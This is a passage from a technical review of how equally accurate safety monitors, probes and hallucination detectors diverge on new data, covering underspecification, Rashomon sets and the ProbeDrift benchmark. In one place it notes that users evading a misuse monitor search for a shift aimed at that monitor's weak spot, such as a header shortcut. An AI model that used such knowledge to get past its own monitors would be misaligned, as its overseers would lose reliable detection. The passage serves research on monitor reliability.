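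D'Amour and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because they mostly changed only the seed, and developers make many other arbitrary choices. The seed can affect the safety of newer language models too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model five times with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. Its score on a benchmark of harmful behaviour ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

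### Accuracy on the line

Much evidence also shows that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do better on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on in-distribution images against its accuracy on a shifted set, after rescaling both with the inverse normal distribution function Φ⁻¹. For one pair of image collections, the 1,060 models fell almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.997). For satellite photographs taken in later years than the training images, R² was 0.984 across 162 models. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

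Miller and colleagues point out that if the shifts that matter follow such a line, a developer can choose the best model for new data by choosing the best one in-distribution. They also found shifts that do not follow such a line.

A line that closely fits accuracy on new data against in-distribution accuracy may still be useless for ranking tied models. Suppose a group of models has in-distribution accuracies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and their accuracies on new data scatter around a line of slope 1 with a standard deviation of 1 point. The line then explains 100/(100 + 1), or 99%, of the variation in accuracy on new data. Among nearly tied models, whose in-distribution accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the scatter is still 1 point, so the line explains only 0.01/(0.01 + 1), or about 1%, of the variation.

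By the same arithmetic, the objection is right when models scatter around the line by only a point. The developer still can't predict which tied model will do best, but it hardly matters. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for some shifts every model trained in the usual way lies within one point of the line, in which case two exactly tied models could differ by at most two points on the new data. The choice matters a great deal on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate at detecting tumours in images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. The variation persisted when the researchers averaged each design's results over ten training runs.

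### When the shift depends on the model

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why lines appear. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, and a linear classifier with weights w separates them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by a and their spread σ by c. It also moves their centres a distance b in opposite directions along a random line u. The accuracies then satisfy

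Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (a/c) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (b/cσ) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and u. The first term is a straight line, the same for every classifier. The second depends on the classifier, but in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The cosine is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions, so the second term nearly vanishes.

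This result requires the shift to be unrelated to the classifier. Miller and colleagues note that the line can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar result for a simplified neural network whose first layer is random. Two such networks with different random layers have almost the same in-distribution error, but a small shift aimed at one can triple its error and leave the other's almost unchanged. Users trying to get past a misuse monitor are looking for such a shift. A shift can also affect a monitor's weak point by accident, as when monitor B lost its header.

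### When better accuracy makes things worse

Higher in-distribution accuracy can even go with lower accuracy on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) reused the tissue images to test ten neural networks that differed only in their training seed. They froze each network and trained linear classifiers on its internal features, much as a developer trains a linear probe on a language model. Each network had 100 classifiers, from ten seeds at ten training lengths, for a total of 1,000. For nearly every network, training the classifier longer improved accuracy on the familiar hospitals and reduced it on the new one.

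The pattern was clearer in groups of 24 classifiers trained with a penalty for relying on the same features. Some of these classifiers were less accurate than the ordinary ones on familiar hospitals but more accurate on the new one. The two accuracies rose together up to a point, after which further gains on the familiar hospitals came with lower accuracy on the new one.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this trade-off because of the models they compared. When they kept only ordinary classifiers with the longest training and plotted all ten networks together, the trade-off was no longer visible. The plot showed a vertical band of classifiers with similar in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracy on data from the new hospital, which looks like pure underspecification. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring monitors sees the same band and may already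 have discarded the monitor that would do best on new data. Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, in four of five further datasets, but say it is hard to estimate how common they are.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2024) shows that label errors combined with irrelevant input features can also be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on new data negative. Developers who use a language model to label their training examples should expect some label errors.

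The positive trends may be partly a product of the benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift in the data reveals reliance on a shortcut. They prove that under these conditions, the strong positive correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show the correlation, which suggests that those benchmarks change the data without making the shortcut misleading. The correlation on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will stay accurate when its shortcut stops working.

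Averages can also hide the problem. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched standard benchmarks and found groups of related examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the shifted test set. Because the method looks for such groups, it can't show how often a developer would encounter one by chance, but groups that large are hard to dismiss as rare exceptions.

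### Does the trend hold for language models?

The best evidence for a trend in language models comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025), which analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints, or versions of models saved during and after training. It compared each checkpoint's loss on general text with its loss on tasks such as answering science questions. The relationship followed a smooth curve whose position depended mainly on the training data. Model size and training settings had little or no effect on the curve, and even switching from the usual transformer to Mamba, a very different architecture, barely moved it. The paper concludes that two models trained on the same data to a similar loss will perform very similarly on other tasks.

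If that carried over to monitors, developers could worry much less about ties. But the checkpoints range from barely trained models to finished ones, so much of the fit comes from large differences in quality, as in the image studies. The main comparisons also average losses over several tasks, which can hide differences on individual tasks. And a predictable loss does not guarantee useful verdicts. On one set of hard science questions, the curve fitted the Mamba models well even though none of them ever did better than guessing.

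Studies that hold the model's size or loss fixed find less regularity. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compares 50 one-billion-parameter language models trained on different data or with different objectives. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was misleading when used to predict which of two models would do better after fine-tuning. Other measures taken during the original training cut the error rate of these predictions by more than half. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that models with the same training loss can perform differently on later tasks, especially when the loss is close to its minimum. Developers usually choose among monitors at that stage, when every candidate is already good.

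Larger models may be less sensitive to the seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much language models trained with different seeds differ in their next-token probabilities. The predictions first converged, then diverged, and later slowly converged again in larger models but not in smaller ones. Agreement was weaker on rare words than on common ones, so even large models may differ most on unusual text.

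*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of how equally accurate models behave on new data. The researchers fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At many points during training, they measured accuracy on the original kind of data and on seven other datasets. After subtracting the accuracy predicted by the in-distribution score, they checked whether a model that did better than expected on one new dataset also did so on the others. Sometimes it did better and sometimes worse, with no consistent pattern across models, sizes or training sets. One group of models averaged 86% on one new dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would score 50%. The study covers only one task, but it gives developers little reason to assume that a monitor that passes one test on unfamiliar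 data will pass another.

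## How different can tied monitors be from one another?

Retraining a model 50 times gives 50 models that fit the data about equally well, but many others may fit just as well and differ far more. Statisticians study all of these tied models at once to find out how much they can differ. Leo Breiman named this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) recounts that Breiman was worried about explanations. If several models fit equally well but explain the data differently, nobody can tell which explanation is correct. A developer choosing among tied monitors also has to worry that their verdicts will conflict.

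### Every model that fits well enough

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give a formula for the Rashomon set, the models in a class whose average loss is within a tolerance of a reference model's. Take a class of models F, such as all linear probes on layer 12, and a reference model f_ref, such as the monitor already in use. The Rashomon set is

R(ε) = {f ∈ F : E[L(f, Z)] ≤ E[L(f_ref, Z)] + ε}

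where L is the loss and Z is a labelled case from the source.

Nobody can average a model's loss over every case a source could supply, so researchers use a sample. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) uses the training data as the sample and the model with the lowest training loss as the reference. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) trains every candidate on the same data and keeps those whose validation loss is within ε of a reference model's. The models it keeps are very close to what a developer means by tied monitors.

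The set found on a sample can leave out good models that scored badly by chance. Fisher and colleagues prove how much to widen the tolerance, ε, to allow for this. Suppose a developer measures error rates on n cases and wants the range of scores that near-optimal models could give a particular new input. To be 95% sure that the range is wide enough, the developer must add 2√(ln 40 / 2n) to ε. That is 8.6 percentage points for 1,000 cases and still 0.9 for 100,000, so the guarantee is of little use for ties of a fraction of a point.

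Semenova and colleagues also measure how large the set is, using the Rashomon ratio:

Rashomon ratio = V(R) / V(F)

V stands for volume, or for a count if the class is finite. The ratio is the probability that a model drawn at random from the class is nearly as good as the best one. In experiments with decision trees, even the ratios considered large were around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent. There can still be an enormous number of good trees, because the total number of possible trees is so large.

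The ratio can be large even when the models behave the same way. If a dataset lists age both in years and in days, a model can shift weight from one to the other without changing any prediction, and the ratio counts each version separately. Semenova and colleagues therefore define a second ratio that counts distinct patterns of predictions. The number of verdicts that would change between models is more useful to a developer.

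### How often can tied monitors disagree?

Marx and colleagues use the term predictive multiplicity for conflicting predictions by models of near-equal accuracy, and they measure it in two ways. Let h₀ be the monitor that the developer would normally deploy, and S the set of monitors whose error rate is at most ε higher. Ambiguity is

α = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 when the two verdicts on case xᵢ differ and 0 when they match. Ambiguity is therefore the share of cases on which at least one tied monitor contradicts h₀. Discrepancy is

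δ = max over h in S of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Discrepancy is the largest share of verdicts that could change if the developer replaced h₀ with a single other monitor. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts both ambiguity and discrepancy to models that output probabilities by counting a case only if its predicted probability changes by at least a chosen amount. These adapted measures suit probes, whose scores a developer may want to compare before setting a threshold.

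An example from Marx and colleagues shows how much discrepancy and ambiguity can differ. It has 100 cases with two yes-or-no features, 25 for each combination, and the positive cases are those with exactly one of the features. No linear classifier can get all four combinations right. Four linear classifiers each get three right, so each is 75% accurate, and each fails on a different combination. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. On every case, one classifier disagrees with the other three, so ambiguity is 100%.

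Accuracy limits discrepancy because each disagreement between two monitors is an error by one of them. The share of cases on which they disagree therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two monitors with 10% error each can disagree on at most 20% of validation cases, and they reach 20% only if they never make the same mistake. Marx and colleagues prove more generally that discrepancy is at most twice the error rate of h₀, plus ε. Ambiguity has no such limit. Ten monitors that each fail on a different tenth of the cases have an ambiguity of 100%, although each is 90% accurate.

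When failures are rare, two monitors can stay within this limit and still disagree about every failure. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are hallucinated, and each monitor catches 100 of them and wrongly flags 98 other answers. Each is wrong on about 2% of answers, so they can disagree on at most 4%. Those disagreements could include all 200 hallucinated answers, with each monitor catching the 100 that the other misses.

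Validation error rates don't limit how much two monitors can disagree after a distribution shift. If a software update put the header on every prompt and 2% of answers were hallucinated, monitor B (the header detector) would flag every answer and monitor A (the document checker) would flag 11.6% of them. They would disagree on 88% of answers, although they could disagree on at most 20% of the validation set. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, makes the general point that data with many variables usually occupy a thin part of the space of possible inputs, and that a flexible model class contains models that agree closely there but differ sharply elsewhere, unless something other than the data constrains them.

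### The tied set of a linear probe

For a linear probe, a developer can calculate how far the scores of tied versions could diverge on a given new input. A probe with weights w gives an input x the score wᵀx. Let ŵ be the weights with the lowest training loss, and let δ now stand for the difference between ŵ and some other set of weights. The loss has no slope at its lowest point, so close to that point it depends mainly on the curvature:

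L(ŵ + δ) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ δᵀHδ

The matrix H, called the Hessian, records how steeply the loss curves in each direction. The new weights are within ε of the best if ½ δᵀHδ is at most ε, or

δᵀHδ ≤ 2ε

The weights that meet this condition fill an ellipsoid around ŵ. It is narrow in directions where the loss curves steeply and long in directions where the loss is almost flat.

Changing the weights by δ changes the score of a new input by δᵀx. To find the largest possible change, write δᵀx as the product of the vectors H^½δ and H^−½x. A product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, and the first has a length of at most √(2ε). The score can therefore move up or down by at most

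√(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x)

and it moves that far when δ points in the direction of H⁻¹x.

Suppose a probe reads only two activations, with H = diag(0.25, 0.0025) and ε = 0.005. For the last column of the table, also suppose that the probe converts its score to a probability with the standard logistic function and that the best probe gives the input a probability of 50%.

| New input x | xᵀH⁻¹x | Largest change in score | Probabilities from tied probes |
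|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0.2 | 45% to 55% |
| (0, 1) | 400 | 2.0 | 12% to 88% |
| (0, 0.1) | 4 | 0.2 | 45% to 55% |

For a logistic probe, H is the average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the training examples, where p is the predicted probability. If most predictions are near 50%, p(1 − p) is about 0.25. These values of H then mean that the first activation has a typical size of 1 in the training data and the second a typical size of 0.1, since 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025. An input of (0, 0.1) is ordinary, and tied probes nearly agree on it. An input of (0, 1) is ten times as large as usual in the second direction, and tied probes can make almost opposite predictions for it.

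Tied probes differ most in the directions where the training activations varied least. A validation set from the same source has hardly any inputs like (0, 1), so the validation scores don't show the difference.

Real probes have many more neglected directions. With the 4,096 activations and 1,000 training examples mentioned earlier, at least 3,096 independent directions are perpendicular to every example. H is zero in all of them, so the training data place no limit on how much the scores of tied probes can differ there. Developers usually add a penalty for large weights, which adds a constant to H in every direction. With a constant of 0.0001 and the same ε, the score of a unit input in one of these directions could move by up to 10, a limit that comes entirely from the developer's choice of penalty.

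For ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty C on the squared weights, Semenova and colleagues prove that the Rashomon set is exactly an ellipsoid:

δᵀ(XᵀX + CI)δ ≤ θ

X holds the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and θ is the tolerance. The labels don't appear in the formula, so correcting mislabelled examples would move the centre of the ellipsoid but leave its size and shape unchanged. To shorten the ellipsoid in a direction where the training inputs vary little, a developer needs examples that vary more in that direction. The developer can also calculate how much tied probes could differ on a new input without labelling it. Some methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs use a similar quantity.

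### When the ellipsoid misleads

For other kinds of loss, the ellipsoid is an approximation. It works well in the two-activation example, even for the input whose score moves by 2.0, because the same change in weights moves the scores of ordinary training inputs by only about 0.2. It fails when a logistic probe can separate the training classes perfectly and is trained without a penalty on large weights. Larger weights then always reduce the loss, so the loss has no minimum to expand around. Perfect separation is common when there are more activations than examples.

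The ellipsoid also describes ties in training loss, whereas developers usually compare AUROC or recall. Doubling every weight in a probe leaves the order of its scores unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same, but the loss may rise well above the tolerance. Some probes outside the ellipsoid therefore tie with the best one on AUROC. Marx and colleagues similarly warn that the models close to the minimum of a convenient training loss may not be the ones close to the minimum error rate, so counting conflicts among the low-loss models can overstate or understate predictive multiplicity.

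A neural network's loss can have several separate minima, and an ellipsoid describes the surroundings of only one. *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles* (2019) applies the same idea to a trained network. It finds the directions in which the loss curves most and estimates how much a prediction would vary if the weights moved in the other directions. According to the paper, training a real ensemble can capture separate minima, but this method can't. The user must also decide how many directions to treat as well constrained, and *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) notes that this is not trivial. A single ellipsoid also can't contain two probes that read different layers, because their weights apply to different activations.

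A long ellipsoid means that tied probes could differ widely, but training may never produce the extreme ones. A linear probe with a penalty has a single best set of weights, so every random seed should lead to nearly the same probe. Changing the layer, the penalty or the training labels could still produce a probe that has the same validation score but classifies new data very differently.

### How much do real models disagree?

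Marx and colleagues studied linear classifiers that predict whether a defendant will be rearrested. They used integer programming, which can find the exact optimum, to look for the tied classifier that disagreed most with the best one. On the COMPAS dataset, the best classifier had a training error of 32.7%. Another classifier, less than one percentage point worse, reversed 17% of the best classifier's predictions. For 44% of people, at least one classifier within a percentage point of the best gave the opposite prediction. This share, called ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across eight datasets.

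Those figures are well below the limit set by accuracy alone, which is about 66% for COMPAS. But an ordinary search would have found much less disagreement. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 classifiers to the same data by varying the penalties on the weights, they found a discrepancy of 7% and an ambiguity of 10%. They conclude that such a pool can reveal predictive multiplicity but cannot rule it out. Similarly, a developer who finds little disagreement among 100 seeds of one probe cannot rule out more disagreement among other equally accurate probes.

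Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement among larger neural networks in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. For each of five kinds of medical image, they trained 50 copies of each of four networks, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. All but two of the 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group. The share of images on which the 50 copies did not all give the same diagnosis ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

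Two randomly chosen copies would disagree on far fewer than 50% of images, because an image counts as unstable if even one of the 50 copies differs from the rest. The ties also partly reflect the small size of the ultrasound dataset, and more images could break them. For one network, accuracy on that dataset varied by as much as 16% between copies that the test could not separate, so some copies may really have been worse.

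Accuracy explains much of why disagreement varies between datasets. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two independently trained networks disagree on about as many cases as each gets wrong, provided that their averaged predictions are well calibrated. Two such monitors with 10% error would disagree on about 10% of cases, out of a possible 20%. In a separate experiment, a larger version of one network raised accuracy on retinal scans from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans on which all 50 copies agreed rose by about 10 percentage points. On blood cells, accuracy and agreement both hardly changed.

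Many tied models can also agree on most cases. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 simple scoring systems to predict whether people leaving prison in Catalonia would reoffend. They tested the systems on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two systems chosen at random agreed on 91% of these people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most disagreements involved people whose scores were close to the threshold.

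Singh and Castillo also derive the lowest average agreement that a pool of any size can have, given its average error. A comparable group of scoring systems in the study was wrong about 35% of the time on the same people. At that error rate, average agreement among 78 models could be as low as 54%, so the 91% they found is well above that minimum. Agreement may have been high partly because Singh and Castillo required every system to raise its score for adverse indicators and to have similar gaps in error rates between demographic groups. These requirements excluded many of the models that Marx and colleagues' search could have found.

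High agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. If two models are each wrong on 35% of cases and disagree on 9%, they are both wrong on 30.5%, so they share most of their mistakes. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) gives the same warning to developers who send a case to a human reviewer only when models disagree, because the reviewer would never see the shared mistakes.

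### Same verdicts, different reasons

Singh and Castillo's models agreed even though their weights differed substantially. Spieker and colleagues trained 100 models to predict a car's next action from a description of the scene. The models performed within 2% of one another, but explanation methods ranked the important features differently from model to model. Models like these could start to behave differently if a shift changed one feature but not the others.

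Fisher and colleagues measure how much a model depends on a feature by scrambling the feature's values. They give each case the value of another randomly chosen case and divide the resulting loss by the original loss. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't depend on the feature. Monitor A ignores the header, so its ratio is 1. Half the validation prompts have the header, so scrambling it would raise B's error rate from 10% to 50%, a ratio of 5. The lowest and highest ratios in a Rashomon set show how little or how much a good model can depend on a feature. Here the range runs from 1 to at least 5, so a monitor can do well on the validation data with or without using the header.

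### Arbitrary verdicts or room to choose

A large Rashomon set may mean that many individual verdicts are arbitrary. Marx and colleagues define ambiguity as the share of people whose prediction depends on which model the developer deploys, and argue that those people should have a say in the choice. Ambiguity may also affect some groups more than others. In their data on violent rearrests, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people. A misuse monitor could affect its users in a similar way. If a monitor trained with one seed blocks a harmless request and an equally accurate monitor trained with another seed allows it, the developer can't justify the block by citing the monitor's accuracy.

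The other reading is that a large set gives the developer more options. Semenova and colleagues argue that such a set is more likely to contain a model with another useful property, such as simplicity or fairness. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) attributes both readings to Black and colleagues (2022), who pointed out that when no model is clearly the most accurate, developers can select for fairness or robustness without giving up accuracy. Singh and Castillo cite Rudin and colleagues (2024) for the strategy of searching the set for such properties.

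The two readings are compatible, but the second requires a criterion that the developer can measure, and that criterion may also produce ties. When Marx and colleagues tried to choose among near-optimal COMPAS models by how similar their accuracy was across ethnic groups, 102 models came within 1% of the best result. A developer who wants robustness to an unknown shift has a harder problem, because the validation data can't be used to measure that robustness directly.

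Existing labels can sometimes show that at least one of two conflicting monitors is wrong. Suppose two monitors estimate the probability of a hallucination, and on one group of 500 answers the first averages 80% and the second 30%. If 60% of those answers turn out to be hallucinated, both monitors are wrong about the group. Behzad and colleagues tested an algorithm called Reconcile that finds such groups, corrects whichever model is further from the labels, and repeats until the two nearly agree. Each correction also reduces that model's average squared error. On five standard datasets, the paired models ended up making almost identical predictions. The method needs enough labelled cases in each group where the models conflict, so it can't settle a conflict that appears only in deployment.

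### How much of this applies to language-model monitors?

Researchers have tested very little of this theory on monitors for language models. Most of the measurements come from criminal records and medical images, and the exact searches work only for simple model classes. Fisher and colleagues note that finding the range of feature dependence for neural networks is still an open problem.

The closest test is *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024). It fine-tuned 20 language models to detect toxic text, kept the 16 that tied at a tolerance of 0.002, and examined how their predictions conflicted across datasets and social groups. Toxicity detectors are broadly safety monitors, but they classify text, so the study can't show how long the ellipsoid is for a probe that reads another model's activations. Banerjee and colleagues also studied fine-tuned language models, on general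 language tasks and tabular data.

Developers could fill part of this gap with little extra work. They need only the saved verdicts of 100 tied probes to calculate discrepancy and ambiguity within that pool, and these values are lower bounds for the full Rashomon set. For a linear probe, they need only H and a sample of unlabelled activations from deployment to estimate where tied versions could differ most.

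## Do tied hallucination and uncertainty detectors diverge on new data?

Stacey and colleagues trained three designs of uncertainty probe for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. All three scored 0.63 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) on short questions like those in their training data. When the researchers retrained the same designs on summaries of chat conversations and tested them on the same questions, the scores were 0.32, 0.08 and −0.36. The last probe tended to rate the model's wrong answers as more reliable than its right ones.

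### How ProbeDrift works

The three probes are among more than 2,000 that Stacey and colleagues trained for ProbeDrift, their test suite for uncertainty probes. The main results cover Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. Three of the six test sets ask questions with short answers, about two words on average. The other three call for summaries or longer medical answers, which average 37 words. For each test set, the researchers trained every design on five kinds of data, always with 1,800 examples:

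1. the same dataset as the test questions, which gives the in-distribution score
2. a mixture of nine other datasets, some for the same task and some not ("leave-one-out")
3. one other dataset for the same task
4. several datasets for a different task
5. one dataset for a different task

Stacey and colleagues intended each step to take the training data further from the test data. They acknowledge that the steps also change the length, subject and difficulty of the examples, so the order is only rough.

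They score a probe by its prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). Suppose someone discards a model's answers one at a time, starting with those the probe rates most uncertain, and after each step measures the average correctness of the answers that remain. A good probe makes this average rise quickly. The PRR compares the area under the resulting curve with the areas for a random order and a perfect one:

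PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

Suppose a probe ranks four answers from most to least uncertain as wrong, right, wrong, right. The share of right answers is 1/2 at the start, then 2/3, 1/2 and 1 as answers are discarded one at a time in that order. These shares average 0.667, compared with 0.792 for a perfect order and 0.5 for a random one. The PRR is the probe's gain over random divided by the perfect order's gain, which is 0.167/0.292, or 0.57. The same ranking has an AUROC of 0.75. Unlike AUROC, PRR works when correctness is a matter of degree. Stacey and colleagues mostly measured correctness with AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well an answer agrees with a reference answer.

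### Three probes at 0.63

One of the tied designs, SAPLMA, is a small neural network whose input is the model's middle-layer activations, averaged over the answer's tokens. The other two are versions of UHead, a small transformer whose inputs are token probabilities and attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each earlier token as it writes. The table gives the PRR of all three on short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, along with that of the token-probability score, which needs no training.

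| Monitor | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| UHead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| UHead, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The tie is between three designs rather than three finished monitors, because the experiment changes the training data and keeps the test questions the same. The probe that scored −0.36 therefore has different weights from the one that scored 0.63. Developers usually do the reverse and apply a finished probe to new inputs. The experiment is still relevant because developers choose a design by its in-distribution score and then rely on it elsewhere. But it doesn't show whether the three probes trained on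 chat summaries would also have tied when tested on chat summaries.

Chance explains some of the spread. The main results use one random seed, and Stacey and colleagues report the variation between seeds only for SAPLMA. Over five seeds, the standard deviation of its average score on three test sets was 0.01 in-distribution and 0.05 after training on a different task. Variation of that size is much too small to explain the gap of 0.68 between the best and worst of the tied designs, but a single negative score is less reliable. After training on a different task, SAPLMA with the final layer as input scored −0.33 on one dataset with the main seed but averaged −0.02 over five seeds.

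Other designs also diverged on Gemma. Two hybrid detectors, which combine token probability with a measure of how unusual the activations are, both scored 0.64 in-distribution. After training on one dataset from a different task, one scored 0.52 and the other 0.14. On Llama, the same two scored 0.21 and 0.25, so a developer could not have used results from one model to choose a hybrid for the other.

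### Which design choices made the difference?

To find out why such probes differ, Stacey and colleagues changed one choice at a time, usually starting from SAPLMA. They averaged the scores over two short-answer test sets and one long-answer set, so these scores are somewhat lower than those in the table.

The choice of layer makes little difference in-distribution but a larger one when the detector is trained on a different task. On Llama, SAPLMA scored 0.59 in-distribution with the middle layer as input and 0.58 with the layer four levels below. After training on a different task, it scored 0.30 and 0.18. Many earlier studies used the final layer. Across six language models, the final layer averaged 0.55 in-distribution and 0.05 on a different task, while the middle layer averaged 0.59 and 0.20.

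In-distribution scores were still a fair guide to which layer to use. In four of the six models, the layer with the highest in-distribution score also did best after training on a different task. In one of the four, Qwen-2.5-3B, that layer was eight above the middle. It scored 0.20 on a different task, while a developer who defaulted to the middle layer would have got 0.03.

Some benchmarks give even less guidance. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained probes on HaluEval-QA, which pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was about 0.998 at every layer from about 12 to 24. Linear probes and small neural networks also came within 0.01 of each other on all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Aiersilan tested each probe only on the dataset it was trained on, using about 80 of the 400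 examples for testing. HaluEval is also unusually easy. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on it, and all had an F1 score (a balance of recall and precision) above 0.8, with one at 0.996.

Two versions of SAPLMA that pool activations differently were more closely tied in ProbeDrift. Across Llama and Gemma, the mean scores were 0.58 for the version that averages activations over all the answer's tokens and 0.57 for the version that uses only the last token. After training on a different task, the scores were 0.25 and 0.09. Averaging over tokens also did better in each of the six models, though by only 0.01 in one of them.

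The milder leave-one-out test would not have revealed this, because both methods scored 0.27 on it across the six models. In-distribution scores can also be misleading. A probe that took one random token from the answer scored only 0.42 in-distribution, but after training on a different task it scored 0.20, more than twice the last-token probe's score.

For short answers, the source of the training labels made little difference either in-distribution or on a different task, at least when correctness was measured with AlignScore. Llama probes trained on AlignScore labels scored 0.69 in-distribution and 0.35 on the other task. Those trained on labels from GPT-5, which graded each answer against the reference, scored 0.66 and 0.36.

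Long medical answers gave a very different result:

| Training labels | Measure of correctness | Same dataset | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

A developer who measured correctness with AlignScore would reject the probe trained on GPT-5's labels as useless, while one who used GPT-5 would find that it was the best available and kept two-thirds of its score on a different task. More validation data can't settle this disagreement, because the two developers are measuring different things.

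Architecture mattered less than input. When Stacey and colleagues gave every architecture the middle-layer activations, the one-layer UHead scored 0.21 on a different task, close to SAPLMA's 0.25, and the two-layer version scored 0.13. Adding or removing layers in SAPLMA changed its score by at most 0.04. This suggests that much of the gap among the three probes tied at 0.63 came from differences in their inputs, although these averages cover different test sets from the first table.

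Linear probes scored differently depending on how the researchers fitted them. A linear probe trained by gradient descent did as well as any neural network, scoring 0.52 in-distribution and 0.26 on a different task. Another, fitted with an exact formula after the researchers had compressed its inputs, scored 0.50 and 0.16. Both probes compute a weighted sum of the same activations, so their scores differ because the two procedures find different weights.

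None of these choices brought scores on new data back to the in-distribution level, and neither did more data from the training source. With four times as many training examples, SAPLMA's score on Llama rose from 0.59 to 0.62 in-distribution and from 0.30 to 0.32 on a different task. The score on the different task had fallen to 0.17 with twice as many examples, so its small overall rise may be noise.

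The activations still contain the information a probe needs on the new data. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could still perform well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. The relationship between activations and correctness seems to change from one dataset to another, so the weights that work for summaries are wrong for questions.

### The baseline that needs no training

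Choosing the best of the three probes that scored 0.63 would have raised the score on a different task from −0.36 to 0.32. The token-probability score reached 0.57 without training. Stacey and colleagues compared it with 11 trained methods on two models and four kinds of unfamiliar training data. Only one trained method beat it in those 88 comparisons on short answers, scoring 0.59 to 0.57 in the leave-one-out test, and that method also used token probability. They also tested a hybrid that relies more on token probability as inputs become less familiar.

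On long answers, the token-probability score was no better than chance, with a PRR of −0.01 on Llama and −0.10 on Gemma. One likely reason is that a long answer can express the same content in many ways, so each wording has a low probability even if the model has high confidence in the facts. The product of the token probabilities also falls as the answer gets longer. The trained probes did better in-distribution, where SAPLMA scored 0.32 on both models, but with AlignScore as the measure they too fell close to chance on unfamiliar data, so a developer has no safe default for long answers.

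The result for long answers applies to scores for whole answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) scored individual names, dates and citations within long answers. On this task, perplexity, another measure based on token probabilities, reached an AUROC of 0.76 on one set of answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 0.65 on a set of medical answers.

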